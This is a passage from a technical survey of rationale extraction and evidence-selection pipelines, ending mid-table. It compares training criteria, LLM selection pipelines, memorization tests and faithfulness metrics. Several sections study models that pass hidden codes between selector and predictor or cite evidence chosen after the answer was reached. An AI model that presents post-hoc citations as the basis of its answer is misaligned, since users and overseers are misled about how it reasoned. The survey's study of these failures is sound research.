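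### Two criteria that need no environments

The minimum conditional dependence criterion (MCD) of Liu and colleagues starts from the words left out. Once the smell remark is known, the rest of the review reveals nothing more about the smell rating in the first table. The selector should therefore pick words that make the remaining text irrelevant, $P(Y \mid Z) = P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the full text. In practice it minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

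$$\min_Z\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z)\big).$$

A single predictor learns to estimate the label's probability from the full text and from the rationale alone. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the label has no effect on the text, the unselected text adds no information about the label beyond the rationale exactly when the rationale contains every direct cause of the label. A length penalty removes unneeded words from the rationale.

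They present MCD as an alternative to MMI, but with exact probabilities the two rank rationales identically. Averaged over all reviews, the divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z)\big)\big] = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X),$$

and the last term doesn't depend on the selector. Any benefit must come from the way the networks learn, for example from training the predictor on full texts as well as on rationales.

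Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, propose a criterion that does differ from MMI. Theirs, called maximizing the remaining discrepancy (MRD), ignores the rationale and considers only the text without it, $X_{-Z}$:

$$\max_Z\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big).$$

Removing the taste remark changes nothing if the smell remark stays. The next table gives the value of all three criteria, in bits, for each of the four kinds of review.

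| Picked remark | MMI: remaining uncertainty (lower is better) | MCD: divergence (lower is better) | MRD: divergence after removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.47 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Taste | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |

MRD scores the taste remark no higher than the remark about the bottle, so switching from one to the other doesn't improve the selector's score. Liu and colleagues argue that adding a penalty to MMI can achieve this only if the penalty's weight is exactly right. If the weight is too small, spurious words still score higher than noise, and if it is too large, noise can compete with the true reason.

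The next table gives token F1 on the correlated beer reviews when each model selects about 10 per cent of the words. In FR, the selector and predictor share an encoder.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, as listed in the MCD paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| 2016 design, rerun for the MRD paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT, as listed in both papers | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
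| FR | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The first two rows both describe the 2016 design. Liu and colleagues copied the lower figures from another paper, and the higher ones come from a rerun. On appearance, MCD scores about 40 points above the copied figures, but its difference from the rerun is 4 points, and on palate it is less than 1. The gap on aroma is larger, but the rerun's standard deviation there is 21.7 points, so some of its runs probably failed outright. These results are consistent with MCD being a better way of training toward the same goal. INVRAT's figures also come from elsewhere, so the table is weak evidence that it does worse than the 2016 design.

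MCD succeeds most clearly against degeneration. In the hardest version of the test that starts the selector with a first-word code, MCD reached an F1 of 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR. With BERT on the filtered appearance reviews, it reached 87.1, compared with 29.8 for FR. Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to tuning, and recommend comparing methods on small models until someone understands why.

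MRD's 10-point lead over MCD on palate is harder to attribute to a weak baseline. On hotel reviews, MRD's lead at the same length was less than 2 points, and a method that injects noise into rationales scored slightly higher than MRD on cleanliness (37.6 compared with 36.6).

Both criteria assume that the label doesn't influence the text. Liu and colleagues defend this by saying that annotators usually label a finished text. But the BeerAdvocate reviewers wrote the text and gave the ratings, so their impressions of the beer probably shaped both. A remark such as "overall, lovely" can then be more informative about the smell rating than the smell remark alone. With the probabilities that Chang and colleagues assume, removing either remark from a review that contains only these two gives a divergence of 0.21 bits, so MRD can't distinguish them. MRD would also reward selecting the inserted commas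 in the film reviews.

Repetition is another problem for MRD. If a reviewer complains about the smell twice, removing one complaint may change nothing, in which case MRD rewards the selector only for picking both.

### How strongly the network responds

MMI also gives less reward for repeated evidence. If two independent remarks each predict the label with 90 per cent accuracy, the first removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty and the second only another 0.21. *Breaking Free from MMI* shows this effect with a trained predictor on beer aroma. The experiment started with random words and gradually replaced them with the human rationale. Accuracy improved more slowly once about 60 per cent of the words came from the rationale, so a selector gains little by finding the rest.

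The proposed remedy, N2R, trains the selector to maximize the length (norm) of the vector with which the network represents the rationale:

$$\min_{\text{selector}}\; -\log \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2.$$

The predictor still learns to classify the rationale in the usual way. The argument is that a trained network's weights respond strongly only to the input directions it has learned to use, so familiar evidence produces a vector with a larger norm than unfamiliar words do. In the aroma experiment, the norm grew faster as the rationale became more complete, while the gains in accuracy shrank.

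With about 15 per cent of the words selected, N2R raised F1 from 66.5 to 72.7 on beer appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 on aroma, averaged over five seeds. Adding the usual prediction loss to the selector's objective raised these scores further, to 75.2 and 71.3. The gains on hotel service and cleanliness were smaller.

These results support N2R as a way to find more complete rationales, but the method has no specific defense against spurious words. If the predictor has learned to predict the smell rating from remarks about taste, those remarks should also produce a long vector. N2R would then select them, correctly showing what the network relies on even though the remarks don't describe the beer's smell.

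### Necessary and sufficient words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, define causal rationales in terms of what would happen under a different selection. For each picked word $j$, with the other picks held fixed, they define the conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{CPNS}_j = P\big(Y(z_j) = y,\; Y(\bar z_j) \neq y \mid X = x\big).$$

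$Y(z_j)$ is the label that would result from the actual selection, and $Y(\bar z_j)$ is the label that would result if word $j$ were left out. The rationale's score is the geometric mean over all selected words, and training adds a lower bound on this score to the usual objective.

Nobody can observe both labels for the same text. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) explains that such quantities can't be calculated from frequencies alone, even without hidden common causes. Zhang and colleagues therefore add assumptions, including monotonicity, which means that picking a word never turns the label away from $y$. In the classical theory, monotonicity reduces the probability to a difference. If "negative" has a probability of 0.9 with "gross" and 0.6 without it, the score for "gross" is 0.3. A comma that makes no difference scores zero, and because the rationale's score is a geometric mean,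 including the comma makes the whole score zero.

In a simulation, two features determined the label and a third was a noisy copy of the first. On similar data, predictions from all three features were as accurate as predictions from the first two alone, but the first two had the highest causal score and gave the best predictions when the correlations changed.

The assumptions are hard to meet in text. Monotonicity fails if selecting "great" in a mostly negative review tips the judgment to positive. The underlying causal model also assumes that a labeller works like a select-then-predict model, first marking the important words and then deciding from those words alone. An annotator may work this way, but a reviewer rating a beer they drank probably doesn't.

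*Breaking Free from MMI* reports that, with BERT and 10 per cent of the words, the method reached an F1 of 39.0 on beer appearance, compared with 25.2 for the 2016 design. Liu and colleagues note that assessing every word separately is feasible only for very short texts.

### Correlations that the selector creates

All of these methods except N2R look for spurious correlations in the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that joint training can create them even when the data is clean. A full stop may have no connection with the label, but if the selector picks it mostly in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat it as a sign of a positive review. The paper describes this label leakage as a sampling bias.

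The paper's test adds an attacker, a second selector that tries to make the predictor wrong. For two classes, the attacker $f_a$ minimizes

$$H_c\big(1 - Y,\; f_p(f_a(X))\big),$$

where $f_p$ is the predictor and $H_c$ is cross-entropy. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative one. The remedy, A2I, also trains the predictor to give each class a probability of 0.5 on whatever the attacker picks.

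The attacks nearly always succeeded against the 2016 design on the beer reviews, and succeeded about half the time after the predictor had this extra training. Many reviews are mixed, so an attacker can fool even a sensible predictor by picking real praise from a negative review. The high success rate is therefore weaker evidence of meaningless patterns than it seems.

The paper shows that, in this case, the predictor will still classify real praise as positive with a confidence of at least 0.75. The same arithmetic applies to a full stop. If the selector picks a full stop in every positive review and the attacker picks one in every negative review, the predictor's targets are 1 and 0.5 equally often, so its best output is 0.75. The code still gives the right label, but its loss rises from 0 to 0.29. A word like "gross", if it occurs eight times as often in negative reviews as in positive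 ones, would keep a confidence of about 0.94. A2I therefore penalizes codes more than real evidence, much as the competing selectors in CAR do, but it doesn't rule them out.

With 10 per cent of the words selected, A2I raised the 2016 design's F1 from 48.8 to 57.8 on appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 on aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 on palate. These text results come from a single random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI* compared the methods over five seeds with longer rationales, and there A2I gained only 0.6 points on appearance and 1.8 on aroma, both within the variation between runs. The diagnosis is convincing, but the size of A2I's benefit is still uncertain.

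### A cause of the label or of the prediction

In most of this work, "causal" refers to how the label came about. Liu and colleagues state that they aim to explain the link between a text and its label, independently of any model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that rationales with spurious words "may still be faithfully reporting the model's behavior". If a predictor judges smell from remarks about taste, a faithful rationale should include those remarks, even though they are a bad reason for the judgment.

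A select-then-predict model can partly reconcile the two aims because the rationale is also the predictor's input. If the rationale leaves out the taste remark, the predictor doesn't receive it. INVRAT's accuracy on the film reviews with misleading punctuation suggests that the method changed what the model relied on, not only what it displayed.

The selector still reads the whole review, so it could choose between two smell remarks based on what the review says about taste. INVRAT offers some protection, since passing on taste information this way would also tend to make the rationale's relationship to the label vary between environments. MRD offers less because its predictor trains on full texts and on texts without the rationale, but never on the rationale alone. Its rationales are therefore evidence about reviews, not the basis of any particular prediction.

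Overlap with human rationales, the usual measure of success, doesn't establish that a rationale is causal either, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of this. In the beer reviews, annotators marked the sentences that discuss the aspect in question, not the words that led the reviewer to the rating.

Necessity and sufficiency can also be properties of a model. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the sufficiency of a factor $c$ as $P(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1)$, the probability that the model $f$ outputs $y$ on inputs with that factor. Anyone who can run the model can estimate this, without assumptions about how people assign labels.

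*UNMASK* (2026) takes a similar approach to finding shortcuts in ordinary text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task, each with a rule that a computer can check. Another language model then edits texts to test whether the classifier depends on the patterns. The same kind of test would work on a complete select-then-predict model. One could reverse the taste remark, leave the smell remark alone, and see whether the predicted smell rating changes. That would detect the taste remark's influence through the selector even if the remark never appears in a rationale.

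## Evidence-selection pipelines built from large language models

A large language model can fill both roles in the select-then-predict design, with one call picking evidence from a document and a separate call answering from that evidence. The calls exchange only text, so a person can read everything that passes between them. Unless the two calls are trained together, they also have no opportunity to develop a private code. But language models bring two new problems. The predictor learned much about the world in pretraining, so it may not need the evidence. And the selector generates its evidence word by word, so it can produce sentences that aren't in the document.

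### One new fact at a time

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) applied the design to multi-step logic puzzles. In one puzzle, the context includes the facts that Greg and Brian are lions and that Brian is white, along with unrelated facts about other animals. The question is what color Greg is.

| Step | Selected facts | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brian is a lion; Brian is white | Lions are white |
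| 2 | Greg is a lion; lions are white | Greg is white |

If $q$ is the question and $C_t$ is the set of facts at step $t$, each step computes

$$s_t = \text{select}(C_t, q), \qquad f_t = \text{infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{f_t\}.$$

The inference call receives only the selected facts $s_t$. In the first step, these facts don't mention Greg, so the call can't steer towards an answer about Greg. The method repeats this for a fixed number of steps and takes the last inference as the answer. A wasted step does little harm. In one run, the model first made the useless inference that swans are often gray, but could still work out the color of lions afterwards.

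Both calls used the same 7-billion-parameter model, without further training and with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows average percentage accuracy on ten sets of puzzles. "Chain of thought" means the model writes its reasoning and the answer in a single response.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 280-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.94 | 31.19 |
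| Chain of thought | 41.32 | 44.03 |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75 | – |

These models belong to the Gopher family of 2021 and are far weaker than today's. The figure of 2.94 also exaggerates the benefit, because the model had to write the answer in exactly the right form. When the same small model only had to rank the possible answers, it scored 57.31 without any pipeline. The comparison with chain of thought is fairer, since both methods had worked examples of reasoning to follow.

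The bottleneck here is stricter than in the 2016 design in one respect, because the inference call isn't given the task. The selector, however, receives the question and every fact. Creswell and colleagues consider a context with both a white lion and a green lion, and point out that a user can see which lion the model relied on and decide whether to trust the result. But the trace omits the lion that wasn't selected, and the selector's choice between the two already determines the answer.

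### When to stop, and which trace to keep

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed number of steps with a trained stopping component, the halter, and added a search over alternative traces. They trained each component separately on correct reasoning steps, with different inputs for each, and never trained the whole system to get the final answer right.

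| Component | Question | Full context | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | yes | yes | earlier inferences |
| Inference model | no | no | selected statements |
| Halter, deciding whether to stop | yes | no | latest inference |
| Halter, giving the answer | no | no | latest inference, answer options |
| Value function | yes | yes | trace so far |

In one example, the question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. After two steps, the pipeline has generated the inference that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways increases. The halter receives this inference with the question and classifies the inference as sufficient for an answer. A second prompt then leaves out the question and requests the option that most closely matches the inference. The model outputs "increasing the number of runways at the airport". Without the question, it would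 be hard to choose this option from general knowledge. On true-or-false puzzles, the halter uses a single prompt that includes the question. If the halter never classifies the inferences as sufficient, the system outputs "Unknown".

The value function estimates whether the latest step of a trace is correct. The search generates several possible next steps for each trace, scores them all, and keeps the best few. For example, with two traces and three candidates for each, it would score six candidates and keep two.

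The next table gives accuracy in per cent. ProofWriter consists of true-or-false logic puzzles. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions, given either with only the necessary facts or with distracting facts added.

| Method | ProofWriter, all | ProofWriter, five steps | EntailmentBank | EntailmentBank, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer in one output | 65.4 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |
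| Proof in one output, then halter and search | 85.4 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Selection-Inference with halter | 78.3 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Selection-Inference with halter and search | 88.1 | 63.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 |

Search helps most when proofs are long or there are distracting facts. The restrictions on each component reduce performance only slightly, since the full system scores lower than the second method only in the last column, by about three points.

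Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of a logically valid argument. They guarantee that every selected statement comes from the context or from an earlier inference. They assume that each inference follows logically, but say they can't guarantee it. Their definition also doesn't cover how the system chooses among traces. The value function takes the whole context as input and discards traces that the user never sees, so statements outside the final trace can affect which argument is chosen.

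*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) lists both methods as examples of iterative reasoning with selection, which it presents as a way to improve multi-step reasoning.

### Extracts that make sense alone

Sentences in ordinary text depend on one another, unlike the separate statements in a logic puzzle. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about who revived Eshmun, a young man in a myth. The key sentence says only that "the grieving goddess" did it. The paper's method, markup-and-mask, first adds notes in brackets, so the sentence becomes "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". A selector then picks a passage from the marked-up text, and a predictor answers from the question and that passage alone.

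The markup step never receives the question. This precaution matters because a model given the question could write the answer into any sentence. The selector receives both the question and the whole marked-up text.

Eisenstein and colleagues had no human examples of such rationales, so they prompted PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to write markup, select evidence and answer questions. They kept only the examples that PaLM answered approximately correctly both from the full text and from the evidence alone, and trained a smaller model on them. The table shows F1 for word overlap with the correct answer. QuoRef questions are designed to require working out who or what a phrase refers to.

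| Input to the predictor | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| Extract with markup | 91.7 | 74.5 |
| Extract without markup | 91.7 | 58.9 |
| Full passage, PaLM | 86.2 | 66.7 |

On SQuAD, answering from an extract lowers the score by about one point, with or without markup. On QuoRef, the drop is 26.9 points without markup, and adding markup reduces it by 15.6 points. Many of the remaining errors involve questions that draw on several parts of the text, which no single extract would cover. In other cases, the markup left out a necessary detail. For a question about the name of Fran's son, for example, the extract mentioned Scrooge's nephew but had no note giving his name.

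The markup is machine-written and can be wrong, but the brackets at least show the reader which words to check. Removing them gave back the original text in about 96 per cent of sentences.

### Choosing the spans before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to summaries and paragraph-length answers. Their system copies relevant spans from the source documents, sorts them into groups, and writes one sentence from each group. The spans in a group serve as the citation for that sentence.

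The pipeline has two versions, and only the trained one has a real bottleneck. In that version, the model that writes each sentence receives only the spans grouped for that sentence, the sentences written so far and, for question answering, the question. In the prompted version, which used Google's Gemini Pro as of December 2023, the model receives the full documents with the chosen spans marked and an instruction to cover those spans and nothing else. Because the surrounding text is still in the prompt, the restriction depends on the model following the instruction.

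People compared a prompted variant, which grouped the spans and wrote the text in one call, with ALCE, a method that cites whole documents while it writes. For question answering, the variant's citations fully supported 94.4 per cent of its sentences, compared with 87.6 per cent for ALCE. For summaries, the variant did worse, with 79.9 per cent compared with 89.3 per cent. Its citations were much shorter in both tasks, and for question answering they averaged 48 tokens, compared with 2,153 for ALCE. People took 35 seconds to check an answer from the variant and 59 seconds to check one from ALCE.

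With no bottleneck, the writer could still see text outside the cited spans, and it evidently used some of that text despite being told to leave it out. Of 109 sentences that the judges considered unsupported, about 42 per cent had partial support, and the details missing from the cited span were often elsewhere in the same source sentence or in an adjacent one.

The trained version can't do this, but it got lower support scores from an automatic judge. For summaries, it scored 64.4 with the spans as evidence and 80.1 when the judge received the full sentences around them. The writer had received only the spans, so much of this difference probably comes from the judge handling sentence fragments poorly. The trained model was also far smaller than Gemini, so it is hard to tell how much the bottleneck itself lowered its scores.

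### Answers from memory

In all versions with a strict bottleneck, the rationale is the only text from the document that the predictor receives. The small networks of 2016 had little other information to use, because they had learned the task from a set of labelled reviews. A large language model may have been trained on the document itself, or on many others like it. If its answer comes from what it learned in pretraining, the answer is not based on the rationale, even though the model received no other text from the document.

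To check whether their system relied on the evidence, Creswell and Shanahan replaced the context of each science question with the context of another question. The system's accuracy fell from 72.4 to 9.4 per cent. The accuracy of the model that writes a proof and answer in one output fell from 64.6 to 30.0 per cent, and that of an earlier system, EntailmentWriter, fell from 50.0 to 23.0 per cent.

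They interpret this as evidence that their system relies on its context. But guessing among four options, as in the airport question, would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The two other models had to answer, so their scores may reflect little more than guessing. The pipeline could output "Unknown", the right response, but that option makes its score a poor measure of how much the model remembers.

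A similar test on ProofWriter removed the facts and left only the rules. The pipeline's accuracy was 29.5 per cent, and it answered "Unknown" in 69.7 per cent of cases. It must therefore have been right on almost all the questions it did answer, far better than chance. Some answers could probably be inferred from the rules alone, a possibility Creswell and Shanahan mention.

A correct answer without evidence shows only that the model could have answered from memory. Altering the evidence is a better test of whether it controls the answer. If a passage says that Einstein was born in 1889, the passage controlled the answer if the model outputs 1889, but not if it still outputs the correct year, 1879. *Search From the Start* (2026) uses this example and measures the model's preference as $\log P(\text{original}) - \log P(\text{altered})$. Models that had learned to use search results during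 pretraining shifted more towards the altered evidence than baseline models did, so how much a model relies on evidence depends partly on training.

Eisenstein and colleagues changed names throughout SQuAD passages, for example from Winston Churchill to Patti Smith. F1 fell by 3 to 4 points for all their models, including the one that read the full passage. Some of this drop may be due to sentences that became ungrammatical, so they conclude that the models relied mainly on the text. However, when an extract didn't contain the answer, the predictor often produced an answer that wasn't there. A bottleneck can therefore encourage answers from outside the evidence when the extract is poor.

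*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models more systematically. It used 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known topics and ten versions of each, with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. Rules kept the documents coherent, so that casualty figures still added up and events stayed in order. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

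| Model | Real documents | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67 | 90.28 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75 | 88.80 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.92 | 75.61 |

Familiar content helps by only a few points, so most of these questions don't require memory. When the models failed on reasoning questions about invented documents, they gave the answer from the real document only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time. This low rate offers limited reassurance, because if every name in the document and question is new, little remains to prompt the model to recall the real answer.

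Replacing only some of the names and numbers in a document creates a sharper conflict with the model's memory, because familiar names then appear alongside false facts. In the three models that Tighidet and colleagues discuss, accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. This suggests that memory interferes most when about half of a document's details are invented.

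The size of such effects depends on the task and on how researchers measure them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on turning structured data into text, sometimes with false facts in the data. One language-model judge rated the texts only 0.05 points less faithful on a five-point scale when the facts were false. Another judge's ratings differed by three to four times as much, which is still a small effect.

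Predictors may be more likely to answer from memory when the extract is short. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a capital city. Replacing the brief statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text, with a median increase of 0.19 in probability. The two texts differed in more than length, so length may not explain the increase. Still, a selector that reduces a page to one line could well remove text that would have kept the predictor from relying on memory.

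Of these tests, only those by Creswell and Shanahan and by Eisenstein and colleagues used a pipeline in which a selector chose the evidence. The tests show that recent models usually follow the text they receive, but not that the answer in a given pipeline came from the rationale. To find that out, one would have to alter the rationale and rerun the predictor.

### Rewriting instead of copying

A language model that writes out its evidence can change the wording, unlike the selector in the 2016 design, which outputs a mask. Creswell and colleagues found that their selector often made facts up when it could write freely, so they had the model score each statement in the context and took the most probable one. In the later version, the model outputs sentence numbers and a program inserts the corresponding text.

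Both solutions reduce selection to a choice from a list, and they work well. The model that wrote the proof and answer together used invented facts in 60 per cent of the EntailmentBank problems with distractors. The pipeline used invented facts in none of those problems and in 1 per cent of the problems without distractors, which Creswell and Shanahan attribute to badly formatted output.

A list of sentences is less useful when the evidence is part of a sentence or runs across two. Eisenstein and colleagues let their selector write the extract freely, and the extract matched the marked-up text exactly in 90.6 per cent of cases on SQuAD and 92.3 per cent on QuoRef. Slobodkin and colleagues search for each span in the source documents and discard it if it isn't there. Their trained version also blocks word sequences that don't occur in those documents.

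*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) enforces copying while the model writes. After an opening bracket, the model can only continue a passage found in the documents or close the bracket. Suppose the source contains "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "[August". It can now write "2" or close the bracket, but it can't skip to "1955", because the program gives every other continuation a probability of zero.

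They compared this method, CHyD, with prompts that ask for quotations in brackets but don't enforce them. The table gives averages over four datasets.

| Model | Exact quotations, prompted (%) | Exact quotations, enforced (%) | Quotation matches the reference answer, prompted (%) | Quotation matches the reference answer, enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 21.4 |
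| Mistral Nemo | 63.9 | 98.5 | 24.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1 | 100.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 |

With prompting alone, only 37.1 per cent of Mistral Nemo's quotations on one set of medical questions were exact. The few failures under enforcement seem to occur when the model produces the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which doesn't trigger the copying mode. Enforcement roughly doubled the time per answer, to about three seconds, and had little effect on fluency. These are small models, and larger ones may well copy more accurately without enforcement.

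An exact quotation can still be the wrong one. NEST, a method that copies text mainly to save time, reached 99.0 per cent exact quotations with Qwen3, but only 5.3 per cent of them matched the reference answer. A quotation can also mislead by starting or stopping in the wrong place. For example, "chest pain" is an exact quotation from "denies chest pain". CHyD doesn't restrict the text outside the brackets, and the model reads all the documents while it writes, so the answer around an exact quotation may come from another passage or from memory.

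Other recent systems also focus on extraction. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers with word-for-word spans. Its benchmark pairs 20 questions with five retrieved passages each, and 53 of the 100 passages contain no relevant evidence. This is useful because an extractor that must always return something would present irrelevant text from those 53 passages as evidence. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, divide the work into extraction, validation and enumeration, so that the answer is also less likely to omit something. They report that performance levels off because natural language is ambiguous.

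### Deciding first and finding support afterwards

Even when the evidence is copied exactly and the predictor sees nothing else, the selector may have chosen that evidence to fit an answer it had already reached. Some systems openly identify evidence after the answer. In *PaperTrail* (2026), one language model answers a question about research papers, and another then breaks the answer into claims and evidence. This works with any answer, however a model produced it. The evidence is useful for checking whether the answer is true, but it can't explain how the model reached it.

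A single model that writes an answer and its citations together can also choose the citations to fit an answer it already has. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, already has the answer "Berlin", and looks for a document that agrees. The citation may be correct because the document supports the answer, even though the model didn't use the document to produce that answer.

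Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by copying words from a model's answer into another passage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read five passages and correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight", citing an article about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a passage about a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon passage.

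| Dataset | Citations that moved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0 |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1 |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8 |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9 |

Without the planted words, the model produces the same output as before, so the words caused every one of these changes. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the three datasets drawn from Wikipedia. The pooled figure is closer to one in eight, and the test measures how easily matching words attract a citation rather than how many of the original citations were unfaithful. The planted words also make the cartoon passage seem slightly relevant. On the other hand, a citation that does not change may still have been chosen after the answer.

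They repeated the test on three models that other teams had trained from the same base model to search for information, with rewards for correct answers. The rates were similar, ranging from 12.8 to 14.7 per cent on NQ, although one model was somewhat worse on HAGRID, at 18.6 per cent. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. Still, the results suggest that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make citations reliable.

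Selecting evidence before writing the answer doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The selector in every pipeline above reads the question and the full text, so it may work out an answer before it outputs any evidence. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found a strong correlation between a language model's accuracy and how well its evidence agrees with human rationales. We would expect this correlation if the model works out the answer and then looks for support, but also if some texts are easier than others.

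*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a more direct method on models that reason at length before answering. It interrupts the reasoning, forces the model to answer immediately, and compares that answer with the one another model would infer from the reasoning so far. Researchers could test a selector in a similar way by asking for its answer before it picks any evidence. If that answer nearly always matched the pipeline's final one, the selector could have chosen the evidence to fit it, although the answers would also match if the questions were easy.

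Altering the evidence would help show whether a selector is choosing it to support a particular answer. Suppose the lion puzzle contains two white lions and the selector picks one of them, Brian. One could change Brian's color to green and run the selector again. A selector that only looks for a lion of known color has no reason to drop Brian. If it consistently switched to the lion that is still white, it would seem to be choosing evidence for the answer "white".

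A strict bottleneck would prevent the kind of switch that Khan and Bhuyan observed in the writing step, because a writer that receives only the Ledger article can't cite the cartoon. But the planted words could still influence which passage the selector chooses. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment doesn't test this, since their models read all five passages while writing.

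## Accuracy, stability and usefulness to people

A cruder test than altering the evidence is to delete words and measure how far the prediction moves. ERASER's two faithfulness scores work this way. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model $m$ gives to $j$, the label it predicts for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

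Suppose a classifier gives the swamp-water review a 0.90 probability of being negative. With only "pretty gross" and "swamp water" the probability is 0.85, and with everything except those words it is 0.60. Sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.30. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, which is confusing, and some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.

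For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. They also report results for randomly chosen words. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words.

### The choice of judge

These formulas need a model that can read the full text, the rationale and the leftover words. A select-then-predict model's output for a text is, by definition, its predictor's output for the rationale. If the same predictor is the judge, then

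$$m(x)_j - m(r)_j = f(z \odot x)_j - f(z \odot x)_j = 0.$$

A rationale consisting of one full stop gets the same perfect sufficiency score as "pretty gross". One could give the predictor the full text when computing the first term of the score, but it was trained on extracts and may be less confident about a whole review, so the score can be better than the value meant to be perfect.

A separate classifier trained on full texts avoids the circularity, but fragments fall outside its training data. Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness with a wrapper that raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly highlighted words in film reviews from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME scored 0.38 without the wrapper. The evaluator EVAL-X trains on randomly masked texts, so its training data does at least include fragments.

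The scores also shift when the texts come from a new source. Chrysostomou and Aletras rescaled sufficiency to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better, and tested a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift's score rose from 0.29 on Yelp to 0.44 on SST, but the score for random words rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so DeepLift's lead halved. Chrysostomou and Aletras advise trusting a score only to the extent that it beats the random one, which seems right for familiar texts too.

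Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree about which of two rationales is better. For example, a classifier might give the full review "not bad, quite good" a 0.9 probability of a positive label.

| Rationale | Rationale alone | Without the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Good" scores better as a rationale on sufficiency, while "not" scores better on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that rankings can reverse in this way among these two scores and a third, infidelity, which compares predicted with actual changes in the output. The paper argues that "faithful" leaves open which comparisons matter, so the reversals aren't measurement error, and whoever picks a score has to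 justify it for the setting. Its example is the notice that US creditors must send when they refuse someone a loan.

Few papers do this. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, calls both ERASER scores widely adopted. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* adds the two scores, with sufficiency reversed, to two measures of overlap with human rationales and reports the sum as overall performance. Greater overlap with human rationales can therefore offset lower faithfulness in the total.

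### The cost in accuracy

The increases in error that Jacovi and Goldberg reported for FRESH are part of a wider comparison. The table gives each model's percentage increase in error over a model of the same architecture that reads the full text. SST appears with two, three and five classes.

| Dataset | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
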